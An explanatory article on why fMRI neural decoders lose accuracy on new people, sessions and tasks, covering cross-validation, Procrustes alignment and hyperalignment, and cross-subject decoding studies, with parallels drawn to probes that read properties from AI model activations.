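# Why neural decoders fail on new people, sessions and tasks, and what this means for probes in AI models

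## What a neural decoder is and what it means for one to transfer

A neural decoder is a statistical model that predicts what a person is seeing, doing or thinking from a recording of their brain activity. Researchers train it on recordings whose labels they already know, such as "face" or "house" for what the volunteer was looking at, and then use it to label new ones. Decoders have been a standard tool of human neuroscience since the early 2000s. Many work very well on new recordings from the same person doing the same task, but they often lose much of that accuracy on another person, day or task. Researchers have run into a similar difficulty with probes in AI models. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from a model's internal computations, and people want to use probes in situations that their training data didn't include.

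### What fMRI measures

Much of the research on transferring decoders between people uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When the neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses. Haemoglobin without oxygen weakens the fMRI signal by distorting the magnetic field around it, so the signal rises when the fresh blood flushes some of this haemoglobin away. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the rise at only 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline, with a peak four to six seconds after the neural activity. Analysts allow for this delay when they match images to events. For example, Al-Wasity, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment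 of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation*, shifted every signal by four seconds.

An fMRI image consists of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue about three millimetres on a side. The scanner can image the whole brain every two or three seconds, according to *Functional MRI in the Investigation of Blast-Related Traumatic Brain Injury*. Each image gives one number per voxel, so a scan produces a time series for each voxel.

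That number tracks blood oxygenation, and its link to neural activity is looser than the standard account assumes. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) used additional MRI measurements to estimate how much oxygen the tissue consumed while 40 people did tasks such as mental arithmetic. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in the ordinary fMRI signal, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. A decoder can still use such voxels, because it needs only a signal that differs reliably between conditions. But its weights may then reflect the person's blood supply as well as their neurons, and blood supply could also differ from one person to another.

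### One decoder, from scan to score

In the 1990s, many researchers using fMRI to study vision looked for the brain areas that respond most strongly to a given kind of picture, and found one for faces and one for scenes. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) tested whether the whole pattern of strong and weak responses on the underside of the brain revealed what a person was looking at. Six people viewed faces, houses, cats, four kinds of small object and scrambled images. Reading the joint pattern of many voxels, rather than testing each voxel alone, later became known as multivariate pattern analysis (Haxby 2012, *Multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI*).

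The recordings from that experiment are now public, and Nilearn, a Python library for brain imaging, uses them to teach decoding. Its examples use data from the second participant, who completed 12 runs (a run is one unbroken stretch of scanning, here about five minutes). Each run contained one 24-second block of each kind of picture, with rests in between. The scanner took 1,452 brain images across the 12 runs. A decoder that distinguishes faces from houses needs only the 216 images from the face and house blocks, nine per block.

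To prepare an image for a classifier, the analyst picks a set of voxels and lists their signals in the same order for every image. The result is a vector with one entry per voxel, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are voxels. The analyst hopes that the points for faces lie in one region of that space and the points for houses in another. Nilearn's *Decoding with ANOVA + SVM* rescales each voxel's signal to a common range and keeps the 5% of voxels that individually best distinguish the two conditions.

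A linear classifier then gives every voxel a weight and adds up:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

Here x is the vector for one image, p the number of voxels, w the weights and b a constant. As *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex* sets out, the sign of the sum decides the class: above zero the decoder answers "face", below zero "house". Training means finding weights that put the two sets of training images on opposite sides of zero. Nilearn's example does this with a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Voxels with unremarkable responses can contribute a good deal to such a sum. When Haxby and colleagues threw out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories under comparison, the remaining voxels still identified the right category in 94% of comparisons, against 96% with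 all of them. (Their 2001 method was simpler than a trained classifier. It checked whether the pattern for faces in the even-numbered runs correlated better with the pattern for faces in the odd-numbered runs than with the pattern for something else.)

A decoder's accuracy on its own training images doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. Nilearn's *A introduction tutorial to fMRI decoding* trains a decoder to distinguish faces from cats, using 464 voxels and 216 fMRI images from one participant, and it labels every training image correctly. The tutorial calls this score "meaningless". With 464 adjustable weights and only 216 images, some set of weights will fit almost any labelling, even a random one. When retrained without the last 30 images, the decoder labelled 23 of them correctly, or 77%.

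The useful measure of accuracy is therefore the share of correct answers on held-out images, meaning images not used in training. Cross-validation makes better use of limited data by repeating the training and testing with a different portion held out each time, until every portion has been tested once. For fMRI, the portions should be whole runs. Scanner noise drifts slowly, so two scans taken seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is looking at, and training on one and testing on the other would inflate the decoder's accuracy.

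Nilearn trains a decoder to distinguish faces from houses, using 11 runs for training and one for testing, and repeats this 12 times so that each run is tested once. The decoder made no errors in eight of the runs, one error in each of three others, and seven errors on the 18 images in the remaining run. Overall, it got 206 of 216 images right, about 95%.

Such a figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach. With two equally common classes, it is 50%. In the 2001 experiment, the same recordings gave 96% when the choice was between two categories and 83% when it was among all eight. The 83% is more impressive, because guessing would have got 12.5%. Scores on small tests also vary around chance. A coin would get 11 or more out of 18 about one time in four, so the bad run above is hard to tell from guessing, and it came from the same brain and the same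 task.

### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is how well a decoder works, without retraining on labelled data, on a source that supplied none of its training examples. The new source may be another person, another session with the same person, another task or type of stimulus, or another scanner or site. These are all cases of what statisticians call distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

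The 95% above gives no evidence about any of the four questions. All 12 runs came from one person, in one experiment, on one scanner, with grey-scale photographs. A decoder can learn any regularity that holds across those runs, even one that holds nowhere else, and it will still score well on the held-out run because that run has the same regularity. Cross-validation by runs shows that the pattern recurs under the same conditions. More runs of the same sort would make the accuracy estimate more precise but wouldn't answer any of the four questions.

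Each kind of transfer involves different changes. Between people, the layout of the brain differs, as do the timing and size of the blood response. Between sessions the brain is the same, but the head lies at a slightly different angle, and Koc and colleagues note that even very small movements alter the distortions in the magnetic field. Breathing can also shift the signal across the whole brain, because carbon dioxide widens blood vessels. A new task or stimulus may change what the brain is doing without changing the measurement, as when a decoder trained on pictures has to work on imagined ones. A new scanner changes the measurement itself, because the strength of the fMRI effect grows roughly with the square of the magnet's field strength. In practice, several of these things change at once. A test at another hospital nearly always involves different people, so a fall in accuracy cannot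 be attributed to the scanner alone.

The 2001 paper contains an early test of one of the four. Haxby and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which people had seen faces, houses and chairs as both photographs and line drawings, and used the patterns from one format to identify the category in the other. This worked in 96% of comparisons, even with the most responsive voxels left out, so the patterns did not depend on brightness or contrast specific to photographs. However, they compared patterns only within each person's brain, and the paper's only remark about transfer between people was negative.

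### Why each brain got its own decoder

Within-subject decoding trains and tests a classifier on the same person, while between-subject decoding trains it on some people and tests it on someone else. Al-Wasity and colleagues did both with ten volunteers who imagined lifting, knocking or throwing during eight runs. Within a subject, they trained the classifier on 21 patterns (three actions in each of seven runs) and tested it on the three patterns from the eighth run. Between subjects, they trained it on 27 patterns, three from each of nine people, and tested it on the tenth person.

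Between-subject decoding is difficult because each weight belongs to a particular voxel in one person's brain, and that voxel has no exact counterpart in another's. The number of voxels may also differ. In the 2001 study, the part of the lower temporal lobe that distinguished between categories averaged 22.9 cubic centimetres, with a standard error of 2.8 across six people, which implies large individual differences.

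Anatomical alignment is the traditional remedy. Software deforms each brain image until its structures line up with those of a template brain, so that the same coordinates refer to roughly the same place in everyone. The older method, Talairach normalization, stretches and shifts blocks of the brain to match a set of landmarks, while surface-based methods match the folds of the cortex. Either method at least lets an analyst apply one person's decoder weights to another person's image.

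Warping brains to a common shape matches them by anatomy, which also lines up large features of the functional map fairly well. Haxby and colleagues had earlier found that the regions most responsive to faces, houses or chairs lie in a consistent arrangement across people. But the patterns their decoder used were finer than those regions, which measure more than a centimetre. In 2001 they wrote that they could not repeat their analysis across people because existing warping methods were "inadequate at this level of detail".

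Al-Wasity and colleagues mention two possible reasons why accuracy drops on a new person: the warping may be imperfect, or the responses themselves may differ from person to person. Better warping would fix only the first problem. In *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) favor the second explanation. They argue that brains share the information but encode it in fine patterns that differ between people, and that researchers should match brains by how they respond. This is called functional alignment, and hyperalignment is one form of it.

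For a long time, researchers usually avoided the problem by training a new classifier for each brain. This is reasonable for testing whether a region carries any information at all. But if the decoder is meant for practical use, every new person must first spend time in the scanner producing labelled examples. Training on each person's own brain may also suit patients poorly, because their activity could be abnormal and a decoder trained on healthy brains might work better for them.

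### Probes, and the same question in AI models

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word, and the next layer computes new lists from these. A list of activations from one layer has the same form as a list of voxel signals, and a probe is the same kind of classifier as the decoder for faces and houses. It usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the sum as its answer. To build a probe for false statements, a researcher would run the model on sentences that people have marked as true or false, record the activations at a chosen layer and fit the weights.

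Researchers often score probes by AUROC, because accuracy depends on the cut-off between yes and no. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Nilearn's exercise on brain data for faces and cats, each held-out run has nine images of each, which makes 81 pairs of a face and a cat. The decoder ranked all 81 pairs correctly in five of the 12 runs, but only 33 in the worst run, an AUROC of 0.41. A dummy classifier that ignored the images scored 0.39 in nine runs and 0.61 in the other three, so on a test of this size 0.41 is what one would expect from a classifier with no information.

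The two fields share more than their choice of classifier. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, survey how cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning compare the internal representations of different systems. They treat bringing several people's fMRI responses into a common space as the same operation as bringing an image model and a text model into a joint space. They also complain that the fields exchange too little and so duplicate each other's work.

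Anyone who wants to read a model's goals has to train a probe on labelled cases, such as a model following an instruction to deceive, and then use it on cases where nobody knows the answer. If the probe does not transfer from the first to the second, a high score on the labelled cases is no reason to believe its output on the others.

A probe may be tested on a new context, a new model or a new checkpoint, which is a version of the same model saved earlier or later in training. A new context corresponds to a new task or stimulus in a brain study, and a new model corresponds to a new person. The nearest equivalent to a new checkpoint is the same person on two dates with a good deal of learning in between. A change of scanner has no real counterpart. Software can read activations directly and almost exactly, rather than inferring them from blood flow, so a researcher cannot attribute a probe's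 failure on new material to noisy measurement.

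## Why a decoder that works in one brain can fail in another

A decoder can lose accuracy on a new person for four reasons. The two brains may carry the same information along different axes. The new person's recordings may fall in a range that the training data didn't cover. The new brain may lack the information or code it in some other way. Finally, the decoder may have learned something that correlated with its label in the training data, rather than the label itself. A linear mapping between the two brains can fully correct only the difference in axes.

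### How each cause would show in data

A decoder works in a space whose axes are voxels. Andreella and Finos (2020), in *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data*, give a simple example with three voxels in two people. One voxel behaves the same way in both, but the other two have swapped roles, so a decoder that relies on either of those two will make errors in the second person. No information has been lost, and a new decoder trained on the second person's own labelled data would work as well as the old one did in the first. More generally, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) points out that rotating or shifting a set of patterns leaves the accuracy of a refitted linear decoder unchanged, provided it has a constant term and the usual penalty on squared weights. The signs of different axes are therefore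 that the old decoder fails, a new one succeeds, and the distances between patterns (face to house, house to cat) are the same in both people. Haxby and colleagues report that such distances, measured within small patches of cortex, correlate highly across brains, which is the main reason to think this cause is common.

A decoder can also fail because of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose a curved boundary separates faces from houses, and the decoder's straight boundary approximates it well near the training patterns. A person with much stronger responses produces patterns further out, where the two boundaries diverge. This can look like other failures at first, and a new decoder would work here too, but under covariate shift the errors grow with distance from the training data. *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine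 Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis* shows this for a model trained on samples of microbes. Across 27 other studies, the model predicted best where the samples resembled those in its training set. According to Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, recruitment often causes such shifts in biomedical research, because the people who volunteer for a study often differ from the people on whom doctors would use the result.

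A shift is easy to undo if it moves every pattern from the new person by the same amount, because subtracting each person's average removes it. Riemannian Procrustes analysis corrects this kind of offset separately from a change of axes. It is used to decode electroencephalography (EEG), the voltages measured by electrodes on the scalp. It first centers the two people's data, then matches their spread, then rotates one onto the other. *Geometry-Aware Deep Congruence Networks for Manifold Learning in Cross-Subject Motor Imagery* (2025) contrasts it with a simpler method that stops after the centering. Measuring accuracy after each step would show how much of the loss came from an offset and how much from the axes. The rotation step requires labelled trials from the new person. *Transfer Learning for EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) describes it as bringing together the two people's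 averages for each class, and those averages can't be computed without labels. If the new patterns are unlike anything in the training set, no mapping can make up for the missing examples.

If the second brain lacks the information, a new decoder trained on it will fail too, however much data it gets. If the brain has the information but codes it differently, a new decoder may succeed, but the distances between patterns won't match those in the first brain, and no rotation will line up the patterns for stimuli left out of the fitting. This is hard to establish in people because noise also distorts distances, so the clearer cases come from artificial networks. Harvey and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks with different designs did the same task in a similar way, but their sets of patterns had different shapes. They also cite work in which that shape depended on the order in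 which a network had learned its tasks.

*Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* uses the term shortcut learning for a model that learns some variable other than its target. For example, if every face in the training photographs was brighter than every house, a decoder might learn brightness instead. Held-out runs wouldn't reveal this, and a test on a new person who saw the same photographs might not either, because a good alignment would also preserve the response to brightness. Testing with new pictures matched for brightness would expose the shortcut, even in the person who supplied the training data. Haxby's 2001 comparison of photographs with line drawings was this kind of check.

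### A two-voxel example

Suppose person A's brain has only two voxels, with activity x₁ and x₂. A face produces the pattern (1, 0) and a house produces (0, 1). The decoder outputs "face" when x₁ − x₂ is positive and "house" when it is negative, so it is always right for person A.

Person B's patterns are A's turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so a face produces (0, 1) and a house (−1, 0). A's decoder gives 0 − 1 = −1 for the face and −1 − 0 = −1 for the house, so it answers "house" both times and scores 50%. Yet B's two patterns are as far apart as A's, and a decoder that computed x₁ + x₂ would get both right.

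### The Procrustes problem and its solution

To undo this rotation, a researcher can show both people the same stimuli and look for the rotation that best aligns their responses. The stimuli need no labels, because the alignment only requires knowing which responses came from the same stimulus.

Put A's responses in a table, also called A, with one row per stimulus and one column per voxel, and B's in a table B. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimizes

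‖B − AR‖², subject to RᵀR = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every pattern as it was. The condition RᵀR = I makes R orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. (Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who made his victims fit his bed by stretching them or cutting off their legs. The method is gentler, since it doesn't allow stretching.) Peter Schönemann solved the problem in general form in the 1960s, and Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, use his solution for fMRI.

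The derivation starts by multiplying out the square:

‖B − AR‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖AR‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. ‖B‖² doesn't depend on R, and ‖AR‖² equals ‖A‖² because a rotation doesn't change lengths. Only the last term depends on R, so minimizing the distance means maximizing tr(RᵀAᵀB).

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Applied to AᵀB, it gives

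AᵀB = UΣVᵀ

with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal. The diagonal entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, and none of them is negative. A trace stays the same when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so

tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ΣVᵀRᵀU) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal itself, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry of Z equals 1, which makes Z the identity. Solving VᵀRᵀU = I for R gives

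R = UVᵀ

This R takes A's patterns to B's axes. Its transpose goes the other way, so the researcher multiplies each of B's patterns by Rᵀ and gives the result to A's decoder, with the weights unchanged. (For a whole group of people, hyperalignment repeats the same step against a running average.)

### Why a rotation rather than any linear map

For two patterns x and y, written as rows,

‖xR − yR‖² = (x − y)RRᵀ(x − y)ᵀ = ‖x − y‖²

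because RRᵀ is the identity. Every distance between patterns survives the mapping, and so does the gap on either side of a decoder's boundary. The same equation limits what a rotation can fit. It can match B's responses exactly only if they already have the same distances and lengths as A's, so a poor fit is informative. It suggests noise, or two brains that differ in more than their axes.

A general linear map drops the condition RᵀR = I. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, so unlike a rotation, it can correct for B's patterns being a copy of A's stretched unevenly across directions. It can also give noisy voxels less weight and map between brains with different numbers of voxels.

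This freedom is risky when there are few alignment data. If there are no more stimuli than voxels, and none of A's patterns is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map will fit the alignment data perfectly whatever B's responses are. Some linear map would still fit perfectly if B's rows were shuffled, so that A's response to a face was paired with B's response to a waterfall. A rotation can't fit arbitrary data in this way, because it can't turn a weak response into a strong one. A perfect fit by a general linear map may therefore be no evidence that the two brains' responses correspond, for the same reason that 464 weights can label 216 images perfectly. The map may also amplify noise along directions that hardly vary in the alignment data.

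Haxby and colleagues report that methods that mostly preserve distances tend to work better on new data than methods that don't. But they found that loosening this constraint a little improved classification between people. How far to loosen it presumably depends on the number of paired stimuli and the noise in the recordings.

### What the alignment data must contain

Suppose the researcher has only one paired stimulus for the two-voxel brains, and it produced (1, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B. Only two orthogonal maps take B's response exactly to A's. One is a clockwise rotation by 90 degrees, which sends (y₁, y₂) to (y₂, −y₁), and the other is a reflection, which sends (y₁, y₂) to (−y₁, y₂).

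| Response in B | After the turn | A's decoder answers | After the mirror | A's decoder answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (0, 1) | (1, 0) | face | (0, 1) | house |
| House (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | house | (1, 0) | face |

The turn gives 100% and the mirror 0%, but the alignment data fit both equally well. In the derivation above, AᵀB has singular values 2 and 0. Because σ₂ is zero, z₂₂ can be 1 or −1 without changing the sum.

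A second, independent pair of responses is enough to tell the turn from the mirror. If another stimulus produced (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B, the turn would correctly take B's response to (2, 1), while the mirror would take it to (1, 2).

A different single pair would have been enough. Suppose a stimulus produced (1, −1) in A and (1, 1) in B. Two orthogonal maps again fit, the same clockwise turn and a mirror that sends (y₁, y₂) to (y₁, −y₂). Both now give 100%, because the decoder reads the difference between the two voxels and this stimulus varies along that difference. The earlier stimulus, which produced (1, 1) in A, scores exactly zero on A's decoder, so it can't show which end of B's axis is "face".

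The lesson is that alignment data must vary along the dimension the decoder reads. For exact pairs this has a general form. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be A's responses to the alignment stimuli, and b₁, b₂ and so on B's. If the decoder's weights can be written as

w = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …

then every orthogonal map that fits the pairs gives B the same weights, c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + …, and it doesn't matter that the map itself is ambiguous. If part of w cannot be built from A's alignment responses, the data don't determine where that part goes. A film without any people in it might align two brains very well for scenery and still leave the direction for faces to chance.

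Real fMRI data nearly always leave some ambiguity of this kind. Andreella and Finos prove that the Procrustes solution is not unique when there are fewer paired observations than voxels, and they say a typical whole-brain dataset has about 200 observations and 200,000 voxels. They make the solution unique by adding anatomical information. Before decomposing AᵀB, they add a matrix to it whose entries are large for voxels that are close together and small for voxels that are far apart.

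A unique solution can still be wrong. With the single pair (1, 1) and (−1, 1), a light preference of this kind would select a turn close to 90 degrees, which happens to be right. But if B's patterns had been a mirror image of A's, the pair would have been the same, so the method would have selected the same turn and the decoder would have scored 0%.

Noise makes the requirement stricter, because the variation along the decoded dimension must exceed the measurement error. Suppose the second stimulus barely differs from the first and produces (1.1, 0.9) in A. Without noise, B's response would be (−0.9, 1.1), and the Procrustes solution would be the correct turn. If noise lowers the response in both of B's voxels by 0.2, the recording is (−1.1, 0.9), the best fit is the mirror, and the decoder gets everything wrong.

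### Why matching geometry doesn't give matching labels

Even when two brains match closely after alignment, a label may not mean the same thing in both. In the two-voxel example, face and house are equally far apart in A and B, and they would still be if someone swapped the two names in B, so we can't tell from distances alone which point is which. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace questions like this back to John Locke, who considered whether we could ever find out that two people see colors differently. If hues were evenly spaced around a circle, someone who experienced each hue as its opposite would still judge every pair of colors to be as similar as everyone else does.

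Paired stimuli remove this doubt, because the researcher knows what each person was looking at. Some methods try to work without them. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method that learns an orthogonal map between two people's responses. It groups each person's responses into clusters, matches clusters between the two people by comparing each cluster's similarities to the others in the same person, and refines the match with repeated Procrustes steps. This works only if the similarities are irregular enough for one matching to fit clearly better than the rest. With only a face and a house, both possible matchings would fit equally well.

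Paired stimuli still show only that two brains agree on the stimuli in the set. Suppose A's axis separates faces from everything else, while the matching axis in B separates living things from objects. Both axes separate faces from houses in the same way, so a decoder trained on A would score 100% on B with those stimuli. But if B were shown a cat, the decoder would classify the resulting pattern as a face.

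Two systems can represent the tested images similarly and still behave differently on others. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed this in small image networks in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained some networks to recognize handwritten digits, and trained others with an extra term that pushed individual units to specialize in one digit. Both kinds got about 98.5% right. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of pairwise distances, gave a score of 0.961 between specialized and ordinary networks, and 0.958 between ordinary ones. There was also no significant difference on a Procrustes measure. But on heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks got 31.8% right and the specialized ones 28.2%. This gap is small, and because the networks were built to differ, the experiment doesn't show how often such gaps arise by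 themselves.

In the same paper, Bertram and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of mice to compare the whole population of neurons with small subsets of it. Some subsets covered the full range of response types, while others came from a few groups of similar neurons. Most similarity scores stayed near their maximum for both kinds of subset. But on one set of recordings, made while the mice watched striped patterns, a classifier that labels each response by its nearest neighbors had an accuracy of 0.80 with the varied subsets and 0.20 with the narrow ones.

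Similar geometry is still some evidence that a decoder will transfer. Harvey and colleagues prove that when the Procrustes distance between two systems is small, the best linear decoders for the two give similar outputs on average. But that average is over many possible labels for the same stimuli, while a transferred decoder has to predict one particular label. If that label depends on small differences between patterns, the two decoders can give different outputs for it even if they give similar outputs for nearly every other label. The direct check is to test the transferred decoder on the new person's responses to labelled stimuli that were not used in the alignment.

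## Tests on new people with brains matched by anatomy alone

The simplest test of transfer between people aligns their brains by anatomy alone. Researchers train a decoder on all but one person, test it on the person left out, and repeat this for each person. If the decoder works on the people left out, the patterns it uses must be in roughly the same place in different brains.

### Three experiments with a score for the person's own decoder

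Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues (2008), in *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States Associated with Perception*, showed 12 people line drawings of five tools and five dwellings, six times each. Each person had listed properties of every object beforehand (such as cold, knights and stone for a castle) and thought about them whenever the drawing appeared. Decoders trained on a person's own data distinguished tools from dwellings with 87% accuracy on average, against 50% for guessing. Decoders trained on the other 11 people averaged 82% and reliably beat chance for ten of the 12. For a few people whose own decoders were poor, the decoder trained on others did better. The researchers suggest that these people's responses varied too much from one viewing to the next.

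In Reichert, Fendrich and colleagues (2014), *Online tracking of the contents of conscious perception using real-time fMRI*, people watched a looped outline moving behind a narrow slit. The same display sometimes looks like short line segments jumping up and down and sometimes like a whole figure sliding sideways, so the decoder could not rely on differences in the picture. People held down one of two buttons to report which they saw. Decoders trained on other people identified the percept in 78.1% of brain images in one experiment (15 people) and 79.4% in another (10 people).

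Without the images taken around each switch of percept, where most errors occur, individual decoders scored 84.8% in the first experiment and 87.0% in the second, so the loss was about seven points. The 79.2% for individual decoders in the first experiment includes those images, so it can't be compared directly with the 78.1%, which excludes them. Seven points may understate the loss in the second experiment, because the individual decoders there ran in real time and began with only 14 minutes of training data. When the researchers later reanalyzed the same recordings with better settings, individual decoders reached 88.8% with the switches included, against 73.1% for decoders trained on other people.

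Nawa and Ando (2014), in *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, asked 11 people to lie with their eyes closed and, for 32 seconds at a time, either count down from 100 or remember a good or bad event from their own lives. The decoder had to label single two-second scans.

The last column of the table gives the share of a decoder's margin over chance that remained when it was tested on a new person. Comparisons between studies are rough because their methods differ.

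| Study | Choice (chance 50%) | People | Own decoder | Others' decoder | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkareva and colleagues | Tool or dwelling | 12 | 87% | 82% | 86% |
| Reichert and colleagues, first experiment | Lines or whole figure | 15 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 81% |
| Reichert and colleagues, second experiment | Lines or whole figure | 10 | 87.0% | 79.4% | 79% |
| Nawa and Ando | Counting or bad memory | 11 | 82.0% | 70.0% | 63% |
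| Nawa and Ando | Counting or good memory | 11 | 79.4% | 68.4% | 63% |
| Nawa and Ando | Bad or good memory | 11 | 65.1% | 52.1% | 14% |

### Broad distinctions and fine ones

Judging by the table, broad distinctions transfer to new people and fine ones mostly don't. The distinctions that transferred involve large regions that lie in similar places in everyone. Tools engaged areas for hand movement in the left hemisphere, and dwellings engaged an area on the underside of the brain that responds to scenes. When people saw the whole figure behind the slit, activity fell in early visual cortex and rose in parts of the parietal lobe. Activity during counting and remembering also differed in several large regions. But when Nawa and Ando compared bad with good memories across the group, they found only one region that was more active for bad memories and none for good ones. Poldrack, Halchenko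 and Hanson had already tested a very broad distinction in 2009, with a classifier that told whole tasks apart across individuals.

This isn't yet strong evidence, because bad and good memories were also hard to tell apart within a single brain. For five of the 11 people, even a decoder trained on their own brain data did no better than guessing. A signal might fail to transfer between people simply because it is weak.

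A better test keeps the distinction the same and changes only the spatial resolution of the data. Nawa and Ando averaged about 40,000 voxels into 116 anatomical regions and retrained the decoders. For distinguishing counting from recalling bad memories, the accuracy of decoders trained on the same person fell from 82.0% to 75.3%, while that of decoders trained on other people went from 70.0% to 70.8%. In the other two comparisons, accuracy fell by four to five points within people and did not change significantly between people. So the fine detail contained information that a decoder could use on the person it was trained on, but not on anyone else.

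Shinkareva and colleagues also tried to identify which of the ten objects a person was looking at. Decoders trained on other people did this reliably for eight of the 12 participants, which seems at first to count against the pattern. Decoders trained on a participant's own data did so for 11. The study measured rank accuracy, in which the decoder lists all ten objects from most to least likely. It scores 1 if the right object comes first, 0 if it comes last and 0.5 on average by guessing. The best score on a new person was 0.81.

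However, a decoder could do well on this measure without recognizing any object. If it always identified the category but ordered the five objects within it at random, the right object would come third on average, for a score of 7/9, or 0.78. If it identified the category only 82% of the time, it would still score about 0.68, well above chance. So the result on new people may mostly reflect the broad distinction between tools and dwellings. The evidence for finer distinctions is clearer within one brain, where the best individual decoder put the right object first in 40 of 60 viewings. Guessing at random within the correct category would do so in about 12.

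Decoders can transfer to new people even when the measurements are fine. In *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex*, researchers scanned six people at a resolution of under two millimetres within each slice and didn't smooth the data. The decoder chose among seven kinds of sound, such as speech, music and animal noises, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Decoders trained on other people beat this but did significantly worse than people's own decoders, even though the researchers had dropped the participant whose own decoder performed worst. Accuracy on new people improved when the researchers averaged the responses to different sounds of the same kind. Since the decoder had the whole pattern, it may have used mostly the coarse part.

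In *Intersubject Spatial Pattern Correlations During Movie Viewing Are Stimulus-Driven and Nonuniform*, Zhang and Farivar (2020) directly measured how similar local response patterns are across people. They showed 54 people silent clips of sea life and, at each moment, correlated the responses in a small patch of one person's cortex with those in the matching patch of another's. The correlation was significant in 2.7% of the cortex with patches of 5 mm radius, 7.7% with 7 mm, and 10.0% with 9 mm. The significant patches were in visual areas, but some of the later visual areas showed no shared pattern at any of these sizes.

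The average correlation was only about 0.02 in early visual cortex and below 0.01 in the later areas. Low values are expected because single fMRI images are noisy, and the shared patterns did depend on what people were watching. People therefore share some fine structure, but a decoder that relied on it would have little signal to use.

### What smoothing does to each kind of pattern

Many fMRI analysts smooth their images, replacing each voxel's signal with a weighted average of its neighborhood. Reichert and colleagues used a bell-shaped set of weights 8 mm wide at half its height, a common choice. Smoothing helps with coarse patterns but ruins fine ones.

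Imagine that the difference between two conditions forms waves across the cortex. In a coarse pattern the wavelength is 40 mm, so regions of stronger and weaker response alternate every 20 mm. In a fine pattern the wavelength is 8 mm and they alternate every 4 mm. Smoothing with a bell curve of standard deviation σ multiplies the height of a wave of length λ by

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

A width of 8 mm at half height corresponds to a σ of about 3.4 mm, so the coarse wave keeps 87% of its height and the fine one keeps 3%. If the noise in each 3 mm voxel were independent, smoothing would also average it down to about an eighth. Relative to the noise, the coarse wave would then be about seven times stronger, and the fine one would shrink to about a quarter of its original strength. Real noise is partly shared between neighboring voxels, so smoothing reduces it less than this.

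Now suppose anatomical alignment leaves a second person's pattern 4 mm away from the first person's. For a wave, a displacement of d changes the correlation between the two people from 1 to

cos(2πd/λ)

The correlation between the two people is 0.81 for the coarse wave and −1 for the fine one, because the 4 mm offset is half of the fine wavelength, so every peak lands on a trough. A decoder that used the fine wave would be wrong every time. If each person's pattern contains both waves in equal strength, the overall correlation is about −0.1. Smoothing raises it to 0.81 by removing almost all of the fine wave.

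A decoder could use the fine wave within one person, where nothing is displaced. Smoothing can therefore reduce a within-subject decoder's accuracy while helping a between-subject decoder. Nawa and Ando's regional averages are a cruder form of smoothing, and they reduced accuracy only for the within-subject decoders.

### Decoders built on a group and tested on other cohorts

Leaving out one person at a time still tests the decoder on someone scanned with the same scanner, instructions and stimuli as the training group. Some researchers go further and fit one set of weights, often called a brain signature, to data from a whole group, then apply it unchanged to independent cohorts. A well-known example is the neurologic pain signature that Wager and colleagues published in 2013.

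In *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) built three such decoders from brain scans of 59 people in China who watched short film clips. One separates unpleasant clips from neutral ones. The other two separate just watching an unpleasant clip from regulating one's feelings about it, either by acceptance (letting the feeling be) or by reappraisal (reinterpreting what is happening). The researchers smoothed the images by 8 mm and combined many scans into one map per person and condition, which made the task much easier than labelling a single scan.

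| Test | Unpleasant or neutral | Acceptance | Reappraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cohort, one person left out at a time (59) | 94% | 78% | 83% |
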